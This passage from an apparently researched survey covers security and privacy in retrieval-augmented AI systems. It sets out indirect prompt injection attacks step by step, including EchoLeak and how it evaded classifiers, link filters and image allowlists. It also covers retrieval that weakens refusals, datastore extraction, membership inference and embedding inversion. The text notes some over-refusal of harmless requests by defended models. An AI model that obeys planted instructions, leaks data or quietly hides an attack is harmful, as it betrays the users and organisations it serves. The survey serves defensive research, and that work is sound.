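The gap between 42 and 4 suggests that researchers have put far more effort into coping with planted text than into keeping it out, but it does not mean that 38 attacks have no defence. RobustRAG, for example, defends against documents planted before retrieval, but the survey counts it under the later stage where it acts. Researchers may also see less reason to write papers about ordinary measures such as edit permissions and document review, which existed long before RAG.

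Another gap is in defences against attacks on unknown future questions or unseen records, which 31 attack papers study but only two defence papers address. Both of those protect private data. By this classification, none of the 56 defence papers focuses on an attack like Topic-FlipRAG, which tries to shift answers across a whole topic.

Some existing defences could still help. An approval rule, for example, keeps out unapproved documents no matter what users later ask. But a test on 100 fixed questions can't show whether a filter would detect a slight shift in opinion across thousands of differently worded questions.

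### OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP (2026), a community that publishes software security guidance, released its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* in August. It describes the list as the work of hundreds of experts, supported by research on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth.

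Poisoning was fourth in the 2025 edition, and vector and embedding weaknesses were eighth. The small drop doesn't mean that either problem has become rarer, because the list ranks risks against one another. A planted document can also fall under more than one category. According to Eric's summary, the 2026 poisoning entry covers training and the stages where a system takes in, transforms and stores data. If the document also contains commands, it can lead to prompt injection.

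OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists insiders and unverified data providers among the sources of poisoned data, and notes that poisoning can be unintentional. Its recommended controls include permissions on the datastore. SC Media reports similar advice from security specialists, who also recommend authenticating sources, auditing them continuously and logging every retrieval.

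In its September announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026) puts more emphasis on limiting the damage. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, argues that security teams should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and enforce controls on what it can access, decide and do. In the retailer's case, the assistant could explain the refund policy but need a person's approval before paying a large refund. A forged 90-day limit might then produce a wrong answer without costing the shop money.

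## How retrieved text can issue commands or weaken refusals

A planted document can give the model false information, such as a forged refund policy, or a command, such as an instruction to look up a customer's orders and send them to an outside address. Retrieved text can also weaken refusals even when nobody has planted anything. Some models that refuse a dangerous request without retrieved text will answer it after reading harmless documents on the same subject.

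### Why a model may obey a document

Suppose the retailer's assistant can read customers' emails and send replies. An employee asks it to summarise a complaint about headphones, but the complaint also contains an instruction to forward ten invoices. The model receives both requests as a single sequence of tokens. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a clear instruction in an email looks much like one from an employee.

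Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. A standard language model has no separate channel for the text it retrieves.

An injected command changes the model's task, whereas a planted falsehood only corrupts its answer. If the forged limit is 90 days, the assistant still tries to answer the employee's question about refunds, but gets it wrong. With an injected command, the assistant may summarize the complaint accurately while also forwarding the invoices, so checking the answer against the signed policy would not reveal the attack. The possible damage depends on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can only write text can mislead the employee, while one that can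 send email can also leak data.

### The first demonstrations and an early benchmark

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". It showed that an outsider could place a command where the model would later read it, whereas earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. For example, Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, followed instructions on the page that the user couldn't see.

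The researchers listed many ways to deliver a command, such as pushing a web page up the search rankings, sending an email, or tricking a user into pasting copied text. A short command could make the model fetch a longer one. The attacks could steal data, direct users to scam sites, or slant summaries. An email assistant might forward the command to other people, spreading it like a computer worm. The attacker often had to state only a goal, because the model could work out the steps. These were individual demonstrations, so they did not measure how often such attacks succeed.

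*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a benchmark called BIPIA. The benchmark has 250 attacker goals, five for each of 50 types of attack. Each test hid one malicious instruction in a document and gave the model an ordinary task, such as answering a question about an email, summarising a news article or fixing code.

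All 25 models followed some of the hidden instructions. The average attack success rate was 11.8%, but GPT-4's was 31.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 26.2%. Success rates tended to rise with general ability, as ranked by users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena (correlation 0.64), possibly because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's. This pattern did not hold for code, where GPT-4 sometimes recognised that an instruction was malicious.

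Planted instructions worked best at the end of a document. Among the text tasks, attacks succeeded most often on summarising, where the user's request did not follow the document. Putting the employee's question after the retrieved passages may therefore help a little. The models tested are now old, and an attack counted as successful if the response followed the planted instruction, even if doing so would have harmed no one.

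### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

The attacker could send an email to an employee but had no account at the company and could not put questions to Copilot. Copilot could read the employee's emails and any file she was allowed to open. The attack had four steps:

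1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as a normal business request to the employee.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about her work, and its search returned the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive details and put them into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, and this request carried the details to the attacker's server.

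Microsoft had defences against several of these steps. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email's businesslike wording got past it. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The software also refused to load images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, and the attack sent the data through that service. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee might have seen only a broken image.

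Reddy and Gujral call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click on anything, but she still had to use Copilot, and its search had to return the attacker's email. Access permissions did not stop the attack because Copilot read only what she was allowed to read.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak is good evidence that injection can extract data from a widely used product, though Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

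### Cases since EchoLeak

Researchers have since found similar flaws in other assistants. ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers could have missed the leak.

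The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a variant called ZombieAgent, which sent data out one character at a time using a list of addresses the attacker had prepared. The headline attack, Reprompt, began with a genuine Microsoft link that opened Copilot with the attacker's request already filled in. Copilot then took further instructions from the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed this flaw, which did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

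Commands hidden in retrieved text can leak private data without any web link. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how researchers at Miggo Security hid a command in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, it summarised their private meetings in a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings. Google has fixed the flaw, but a filter on outside links would not have caught it, because creating calendar events is a normal Gemini function.

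SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* describes an attack on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The commands were encrypted, so filters could not read them, but Grok could decrypt and follow them. Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June, yet the attack still worked at the time of reporting. A similar attack had extracted a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot that week.

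All of these cases come from security researchers, and none of the reports identifies a real victim. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing injection tools to use against AI agents. Thefts may also have gone unnoticed, since an attack like ShadowLeak leaves few traces for a victim to find.

### Marking outside text and training models to ignore its commands

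The simplest defence is to tell the model which text comes from outside and tell it not to follow instructions there. Yi and colleagues combined this reminder with two ways of separating the document from the request. One showed the model worked examples of ignoring hidden instructions, and the other put the document in an earlier turn of the conversation. They also fine-tuned two small models on documents containing hidden instructions, paired with answers that ignored those instructions. Special tokens marked where the outside text began and ended. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

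| Model | No defence | Worked examples | Document in earlier turn | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 20.6 | Not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.4 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.3 | 16.6 | 10.2 | 0.5 |

Prompting helped in most cases, but GPT-4 still followed about one hidden instruction in five. Fine-tuning worked much better, even though the test used types of attack that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning left Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, almost unchanged at 4.8, but lowered Vicuna-13B's from 5.2 to 4.6.

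In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI extended this idea to several levels of authority. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any in web pages or tool results. The model became more resistant to attacks, including kinds left out of its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

These results come from attacks that did not adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

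Some developers now publish results from adaptive attacks. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested its own model with an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. In coding tasks, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts and no additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

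The 200-attempt figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who can send many emails. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate is lower, which means that some scenarios resisted every attack. Anthropic has released several models since, and these rates do not apply to them.

### Detecting commands before the model reads them

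A detector can check each retrieved document and remove any that contains instructions. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on Wikipedia text and a collection of instructions, then tested on the BIPIA benchmark, which shares no data with them. This is a fairer test than using data from the training sources, but the attacks in BIPIA were not written to evade the detector.

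The EchoLeak attack evaded a particular detector by using ordinary wording, and the attack on Grok used encryption. Detectors also have to handle harmless instructions, which are common in business documents. The retailer's refund policy, for example, includes instructions for staff to check the receipt and inspect the seal. Removing every document that contains an instruction would deprive the assistant of that policy, but attackers can imitate normal business instructions if the detector allows them.

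### Limiting what an agent can do

The design of an agent can also limit the damage when a model follows a hostile command. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a returns form to the address in a customer's message. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the parts involved:

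- **Planner:** A language model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program to open the message, extract the address and send the form.
- **Reader:** Another language model reads the customer's message and extracts the address. It cannot give instructions to the planner.
- **Interpreter:** Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
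- **Policy:** Before each tool call, a set of rules uses these labels to allow or block the action.

A command in the customer's message cannot add a step that forwards invoices, because the planner never receives the message. The command could still make the model that reads the message return the wrong address, so separating the two models is not enough. The labels show that the address came from a customer's message, which lets the policy allow a blank returns form to go there but block an invoice.

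On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools such as email and banking, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a fairly small loss for a guarantee that does not depend on recognising attacks.

That guarantee depends on how well someone writes the policy. A rule that lets the assistant send any file to any customer, for example, would protect very little. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises writing the plans in a restricted form of Python, because features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

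CaMeL suits tasks that the planner can set out before the system reads any documents. It is a poor fit for agentic search, where the next query often depends on the page just read. It also does not protect against false facts. If a forged policy gives a limit of 90 days, the reader will extract 90, and the assistant may repeat it without breaking any rule.

Companies can also use simpler restrictions. EchoLeak needed private data, an outsider's text and a way to send data out, all in the same session. A company could keep outside emails out of searches that cover confidential files, or stop answers from loading images automatically. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that any outside resource a report loads automatically can leak data. The assistant can also ask the employee to approve actions such as sending a file to a new address.

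### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Restricting an agent's tools does not help when the user asks for something dangerous. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but usually without retrieved documents in the context. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether models still refuse them when retrieval is used.

Researchers gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave much more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

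In 94.7% of cases, the judges found no harmful answer in any of the five Wikipedia paragraphs, which suggests that Wikipedia usually did not supply the dangerous information. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for these cases and for the rest.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
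| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe answers were much more likely after unsafe documents, but safe documents were far more common. For Llama 3 8B, safe documents contributed $0.947\times7.9=7.5$ percentage points to the unsafe rate and unsafe documents contributed $0.053\times31.5=1.7$, so about four in five of its unsafe answers followed safe documents.

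Gemma appeared to become safer, but only because it was poor at using retrieved text. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

An and colleagues read some of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a description of how police track cars with GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from parametric memory, even though it was told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is so unlike the situations in safety training that the model no longer treats the request as one to refuse. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the models' internal workings.

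Some of the "safe" documents may also not have been entirely safe, because two judges had to agree before a document counted as unsafe. A document that only one judge considered unsafe went into the safe group.

An and colleagues also used software to find jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B without documents, but most of these prompts failed when the model had documents in its context. An operator therefore can't use tests of the model alone to predict how it will behave with retrieval, whether it passed or failed those tests.

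### A more controlled test

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of using search results, as the first experiment did. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same subject but without the answer, and random harmless documents. Three automated judges voted on whether each response was harmful.

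Every model was most harmful when it was given a document containing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents and 41.3% with such a document. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figure rose from 15.9% to 82.9%. All of these documents came from Wikipedia, so a datastore can cause this problem without containing anything secret or malicious.

Documents on the same subject but without the answer had much less effect. Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without documents, or less so. Phi was slightly more harmful, and only Qwen was clearly more harmful. Without documents, Qwen refused to answer a question about a chemical weapon. With them, it wrote that the documents did not contain the answer, then gave instructions anyway.

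This supports An and colleagues' finding in only one of five models, which weakens it as a general rule. The experiments used different models and questions, and the newer one was stricter because its researchers knew exactly which document held the answer and could leave it out. All five models were small. The researchers did not test commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

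The models gave the fewest harmful responses when given random documents, so a longer context does not by itself make a model unsafe. But they often declined because the documents lacked the answer, not because the request was dangerous, and those refusals offer little protection. An assistant tested with gardening articles may decline every harmful request, then comply once someone adds a document with the answer.

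### Agents that choose their own searches

An agent could be safer than a system that always retrieves, because it can decide not to search or can look up something safer than the user asked for. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, using Wikipedia as the datastore. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to 313 dangerous requests.

| Model | No search | One automatic search | Agent |
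|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 |

With both Qwen models, the agent was safer than automatic search, but only the larger model was as safe as it had been without search. Using the Search-R1 method to train the 7B agent to give correct answers raised its rate of harmful responses from 27.3% to 36.3%. The trained agent also searched more often.

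Live web access can also weaken refusals. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested five models with no search, with Wikipedia and with the web. Llama 3.2 refused 82% of one set of harmful requests without search, 65% with Wikipedia and 62% with one of the two web agents.

Yu and colleagues conclude that safety reminders in the prompt fail to solve the problem, but their results are more mixed. With that web agent, a reminder raised Llama's refusal rate from 62% to 79%, close to its rate without search. Mistral's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 55%. The margins of error were between 6 and 11 points, so small differences between these figures mean little.

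An agent's own records can also weaken its refusals. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that retrieve notes on tasks they completed earlier. Harmless notes on how to carry out an action sometimes led an agent to do something unsafe it would otherwise have declined, such as lighting a fire in a home.

### Restoring refusals

Filtering the search had little effect in Zhan and colleagues' tests. For the 7B agent trained on accuracy, blocking unsafe queries lowered the rate of harmful answers from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it to 35.2%. The agent could still produce harmful answers from safe documents, as also happened in An and colleagues' experiment.

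Retraining worked much better. Zhan and colleagues retrained the model on about 79,000 ordinary questions and about 12,000 potentially harmful ones. For the harmful ones, they gave a higher reward when the final answer was safe and useful, for example when it explained the law or suggested a legal alternative. They also rewarded each safe search query and penalised each unsafe one. The harmful rate fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same.

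Part of the improvement came from searching less. The agent searched on 68.6% of the dangerous requests before this training and 4.9% afterwards. That is reasonable for requests it should refuse, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the agent handles retrieved documents safely. The method was also less effective on a 3B model, which still gave harmful responses to 15.0% of the requests and to 48.9% of a harder set of disguised requests.

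## What the database can leak

Some attackers want the private documents in a datastore, not control over the answers. Suppose a clinic's assistant searches patient notes, letters and treatment guides. It could leak private information in four ways:

- The assistant repeats a passage to someone who has no right to read it. This can happen by accident. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a general question about radiation therapy and includes details that identify a patient.
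- Someone works out that a record is in the datastore without reading it, which researchers call membership inference. If the clinic treats only HIV, a person's presence in its records suggests a diagnosis.
- Someone obtains the stored embeddings and reconstructs the text from them.
- A doctor's search reveals a patient's condition to the outside company that runs the search service.

### Copying out the passages

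Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tested the first kind of leak with an attacker who could only send prompts and read the replies. Each prompt contained some text to steer the search and a request to repeat whatever the search returned. They used two datastores, one with 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients and one with 500,000 emails from Enron employees. The system retrieved two documents per prompt.

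With 250 prompts built around random web text, the search returned 452 different emails. GPT-3.5 Turbo copied at least 20 tokens from the email datastore in response to 116 of the prompts, and from the medical datastore in response to 115. Prompts seeking specific information did better. With 250 prompts per datastore, they extracted 148 medical conversations about chosen diseases and 205 pieces of personal information, such as phone numbers, from the emails.

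Summarising the passages before they were given to the generator roughly halved the leakage from random prompts. It did little against targeted prompts, and in the email test it slightly increased the amount of personal information leaked. A summary keeps whatever is relevant to the question, so it keeps the information a targeted attacker asks for.

### Less leakage from training data

Zeng and colleagues also found a privacy benefit. They tried to extract the Enron emails from the weights of GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose training data included them. The table shows how much they recovered when they added different text to the prompt. The first three columns of results come from 5,000 prompts, and the last from 1,000 prompts that each gave the model the start of an email to continue.

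| Added text | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Web addresses | Emails continued from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 34 | 213 |
| Random characters | 62 | 17 | 24 | 211 |
| Retrieved medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 15 | 34 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| Retrieved emails from another collection | 4 | 17 | 21 | 33 |

Adding random characters to the prompt cut the number of leaked email addresses by three-quarters, so part of the benefit of retrieval may come from having any extra text there. But random characters barely changed the results in the last column, where retrieved text made a large difference.

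The bottom row doesn't count the personal data that the model leaked from the retrieved emails in that test: 20 email addresses, 65 phone numbers and 66 web addresses. Retrieval reduced one leak but introduced another, so it improves privacy overall only if the datastore contains nothing sensitive. The benefit also depends on the system running a search, which an agent may not do. These results come from one small, old model.

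### Extraction with ordinary questions

An open request to repeat the retrieved text is easy to refuse. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, present RAGCrawler, which asks ordinary-looking questions instead. It keeps a map of the facts it has learned and asks about the gaps. They measured its success by coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{B}D_k(q_t)\right|}{|D|}$$

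Here $D$ is the datastore, $B$ is the number of questions, and $D_k(q_t)$ is the set of $k$ documents retrieved for question $q_t$. The top line counts each document once, however often the search returns it.

With 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler covered an average of 66.8% of the documents across four document collections and four models. IKEA, an earlier method that also uses ordinary questions, covered 46.1%. RAGThief, which openly asks for the text, covered 9.6%. It got nothing from GPT-4o mini, while RAGCrawler covered between 46.5% and 79.9% with that model. A language model checking for suspicious intent flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions, because each one looks harmless on its own.

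These collections held only 1,000 documents each, and the system retrieved ten per question, so 1,000 questions returned 10,000 results, counting repeats. To retrieve 66.8% of a million documents, an attacker would need 66,800 questions even if no document came up twice.

Coverage also counts documents that the system retrieved, even if little of their text reached the attacker. An answer may use one sentence from ten documents. Yao and colleagues therefore built copies of the assistant from the stolen answers. With material from RAGCrawler, the copies could answer 38% to 53% of test questions, so the stolen material was useful but far from complete.

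*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack that openly requests the text recovered up to 96.9% of a datastore. It recovered 50.7% to 96.3% when systems screened both questions and answers. These figures are not comparable with RAGCrawler's coverage because SNAPRAG tries to recover the passages themselves.

An operator can limit how many questions each account asks and how many passages each question retrieves. On one collection, RAGCrawler's coverage rose from about 28% with five passages per question to more than 60% with twenty. An operator can also review an account's questions together, which should reveal more than checking them one at a time. Yao and colleagues recommend this but did not test it.

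### Finding out whether a record is there

An attacker who tries membership inference usually wants to know whether the datastore contains a particular record. In one method from Xu and colleagues' survey, the attacker asks questions that the system can answer only if it holds that record. For example, someone with a copy of a patient's referral letter could ask about an unusual detail in it. A correct answer suggests that the clinic's datastore contains the letter. Another method is to compare the system's output with the record.

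Refusals can also reveal whose records are in the database. If an assistant says "I can't discuss that patient" for real patients and "I found no record" for everyone else, it confirms who is a patient. It should give the same reply in both cases.

Membership inference also has a legitimate use. S-RAG, another method in the survey, lets people check whether a system has indexed their personal data, even if they aren't allowed to look inside the system.

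According to the survey, researchers measure leaks in units that can't be converted into one another. Some count exact copies, others measure the share of personal details recovered, and membership studies often report how well an attack distinguishes records in the database from records that aren't. Readers can't tell from these figures which attack is worse.

### Turning embeddings back into text

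Embeddings mean nothing to a human reader, so a company may assume that its index is anonymous. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this is a mistake. Their program, Vec2Text, looks for the text $\hat{x}$ whose embedding is most similar to a stolen embedding $e$:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x\cos(\phi(x),e)$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding model, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Trying every possible text would take far too long, so Vec2Text guesses a text, embeds it and compares the result with the stolen embedding. A trained network uses the difference to correct the guess, and Vec2Text repeats this up to 50 times.

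Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia extracts word for word, but at most 1% without the correction steps. On 32-token extracts from clinical notes, in which invented names replaced the real ones, it recovered only 26% exactly but got 89% of the full names right. A reconstruction can therefore contain many mistakes and still identify a patient.

Longer texts were harder to reconstruct. With an OpenAI embedding model, the share recovered exactly fell from 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8.0% for texts of about 81 tokens. For documents of about 128 tokens, close to the length of a 100-word passage, the reconstructions scored between 52 and 65 out of 100 for matching the original words.

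The attacker must know which embedding model the company used and be able to run it on any text. This is realistic for a commercial model, since anyone can open an account. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) assumed the same knowledge and access but tested newer models with an attack that needed less computation, making at most five corrections. They recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed. For general prompts, the figures were 24.5% and 18.5%.

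The health prompts were 60 to 80 characters long and often followed familiar patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, so they were probably easier to guess than clinical notes. When the test used GTR-base, the model behind the earlier 92%, it recovered only 14.8% of the health prompts. The recovery rate depends heavily on the text and the attacker's effort.

Keeping the embedding model's name secret would hinder this attack, but the length of the embeddings can help an attacker guess it. Those from text-embedding-3-small contain 1,536 numbers, while those from mistral-embed contain 1,024.

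A company should therefore protect an index as carefully as the documents it came from, and delete a record's embeddings when it deletes the record. Often a thief would not need to reconstruct the text from embeddings, because the system must also store the original passages to give them to the generator. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found no proposals for protecting those stored passages.

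### What the search provider sees

If a doctor searches for a named patient and "HIV treatment" through an outside service, the provider sees both the name and the condition and may log them. Some companies send only embeddings to the provider, which returns the number of the matching document. This hides less than it seems to, because queries are short and short texts are the easiest to reconstruct from their embeddings. Vec2Text exactly recovered 66% of a set of Quora questions that averaged 16 tokens.

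The clinic could remove names before searching, but then the doctor couldn't search for a particular patient. It could instead run the search on its own computers, or use encryption that still allows searching. Xu and colleagues describe ppRAG, which encrypts embeddings while preserving the distances between them, so the provider can still rank passages.

An agent can also leak private data through its web searches. After reading a patient's note, it may include details from the note in a search, even if the doctor's question contained nothing private.

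### Checking permissions before the search

Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's assistant why a patient missed an appointment. The search covers every record and returns a psychiatrist's note, along with an instruction not to share such notes with receptionists. The generator then has to withhold the note's contents from every answer, even if the receptionist requests a translation or summary, or asks a series of yes-or-no questions. An instruction can't guarantee this, and the extraction experiments show how often models reveal what is in their context.

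The system should instead check which records the receptionist may read and search only those, so that the generator never receives a note it shouldn't repeat to her. It should take her identity from her login, not from anything she types.

Removing forbidden passages after the ranking is safer than relying on the generator to withhold them. But if the top five passages are all forbidden, the receptionist gets nothing, even if the sixth would have answered her question. She may also infer from the missing results that a hidden record matches her search.

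Each passage and embedding needs the same access rules as its source document, and the system has to update them when the document's rules change. It also has to check permissions before reusing a saved answer, or the assistant may show a receptionist an answer it wrote for a psychiatrist. If the datastore links records, a search can follow a link from a permitted record to a forbidden one. Retrieval Pivot, a method in Xu and colleagues' survey, checks permission at every link to prevent this.

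Permission checks don't help when an attacker misuses someone's legitimate access, as in EchoLeak, or when the permissions themselves are too loose. Bodea and colleagues note that many organisations let employees open every stored document. An assistant makes this riskier because it can find a sensitive file that an employee would never have come across.

### Differential privacy

Permissions can't protect individuals when the clinic wants outsiders to learn from its records, for example by asking which treatments tend to work. Differential privacy is designed for such cases, and adds randomness so that no single record has much effect on the output.

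Let $M$ be the system and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datastores that differ by one record. The system is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives more privacy. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.11. At $\varepsilon=1$ the factor is 2.7, and at $\varepsilon=10$ it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

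The definition also limits membership inference. If an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's record is in the database (odds of 1 to 9), one answer at $\varepsilon=1$ can raise that chance to at most 23% (odds of 2.7 to 9).

Each answer reveals a little more, so the operator sets a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total $\varepsilon$. In the simplest accounting, the values add up, so ten questions at $\varepsilon=0.1$ total 1, and 1,000 questions, the number RAGCrawler sent, would total 100. More careful accounting gives smaller totals, but they still grow with every question. Once the budget runs out, the system has to stop using the private records. The budget also has to cover all users together, because attackers can open several accounts and combine the answers.

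One way around this is to use the budget only once. Xu and colleagues describe DP-SynRAG, which creates an artificial collection from the private records with differential privacy. The assistant then searches only that collection, so further questions use no more of the budget.

By definition, differential privacy limits how accurately a system can answer questions that depend on a single record. Suppose the system would guess a patient's dose correctly 5% of the time without her record. At $\varepsilon=1$, adding her record can raise this to at most 13.6%. A doctor who needs the dose should have permission to read the record directly. Differential privacy suits questions about patterns across many patients, where no single record matters much.

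Evidence on how much privacy controls degrade performance is limited. Xu and colleagues say that these controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality, but they don't give a figure. Morris and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by adding random noise to embeddings. At one noise level, search quality fell by about 2% across 15 tasks, while the reconstructed text's similarity to the original fell to 13% of its previous score. The loss in search quality is small, but they didn't set the noise to meet any value of $\varepsilon$, so it carries no formal guarantee. An attack designed for noisy embeddings might also recover more of the text.

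### Which defences researchers have tested

Bodea and colleagues scored each defence for maturity by averaging the share of papers that published code, the share that used more than one dataset, and the share that discussed running costs. The table gives the scores for some of the main defences. The number of papers includes those that only suggest the defence.

| Defence | Papers | Maturity (0 to 1) |
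|---|---|---|
| Removing names and other identifiers from documents | 10 | 0.23 |
| Access control for the embedding database | 8 | 0.17 |
| Running the language model locally | 8 | 0.13 |
| Differential privacy for stored documents | 5 | 0.27 |
| Changing how many passages the system retrieves, or their order | 4 | 0.33 |
| Encryption | 3 | 0.22 |
| Replacing private text with synthetic text | 1 | 0.67 |
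| Splitting a prompt among several servers | 1 | 0.00 |

Synthetic text has the highest score, but that score rests on one paper, *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024), which proposes the approach. The low score for access control reflects only how thoroughly papers on RAG have tested permission checks, not how well they work. Companies have long used these checks in ordinary databases.

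Of the five papers on differential privacy, three implemented it and two only mentioned it. Only one published its code, and none considered computing requirements or delay. A clinic would therefore have little evidence about what such a system costs to run.

The review also found very few tests on live systems and no experiments that combined defences at several stages. Its literature search ended in July 2025, so it misses newer work. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers work up to April 2026 and includes SEAL-Tag, which tracks what a series of answers reveals when combined. Its developers tested it against extraction attacks that adapt during the attack.

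## How coding assistants find the code and documentation they need

A coding assistant is a language model with tools for reading, searching and often editing the files of a software project. Programmers keep those files in a repository, which records every change. The model may know Python well from training, but it has never seen a company's private repository. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a model trained on a repository goes out of date with the next saved change. The paper also notes that the facts needed to answer one question are usually spread over several files, in projects that can run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

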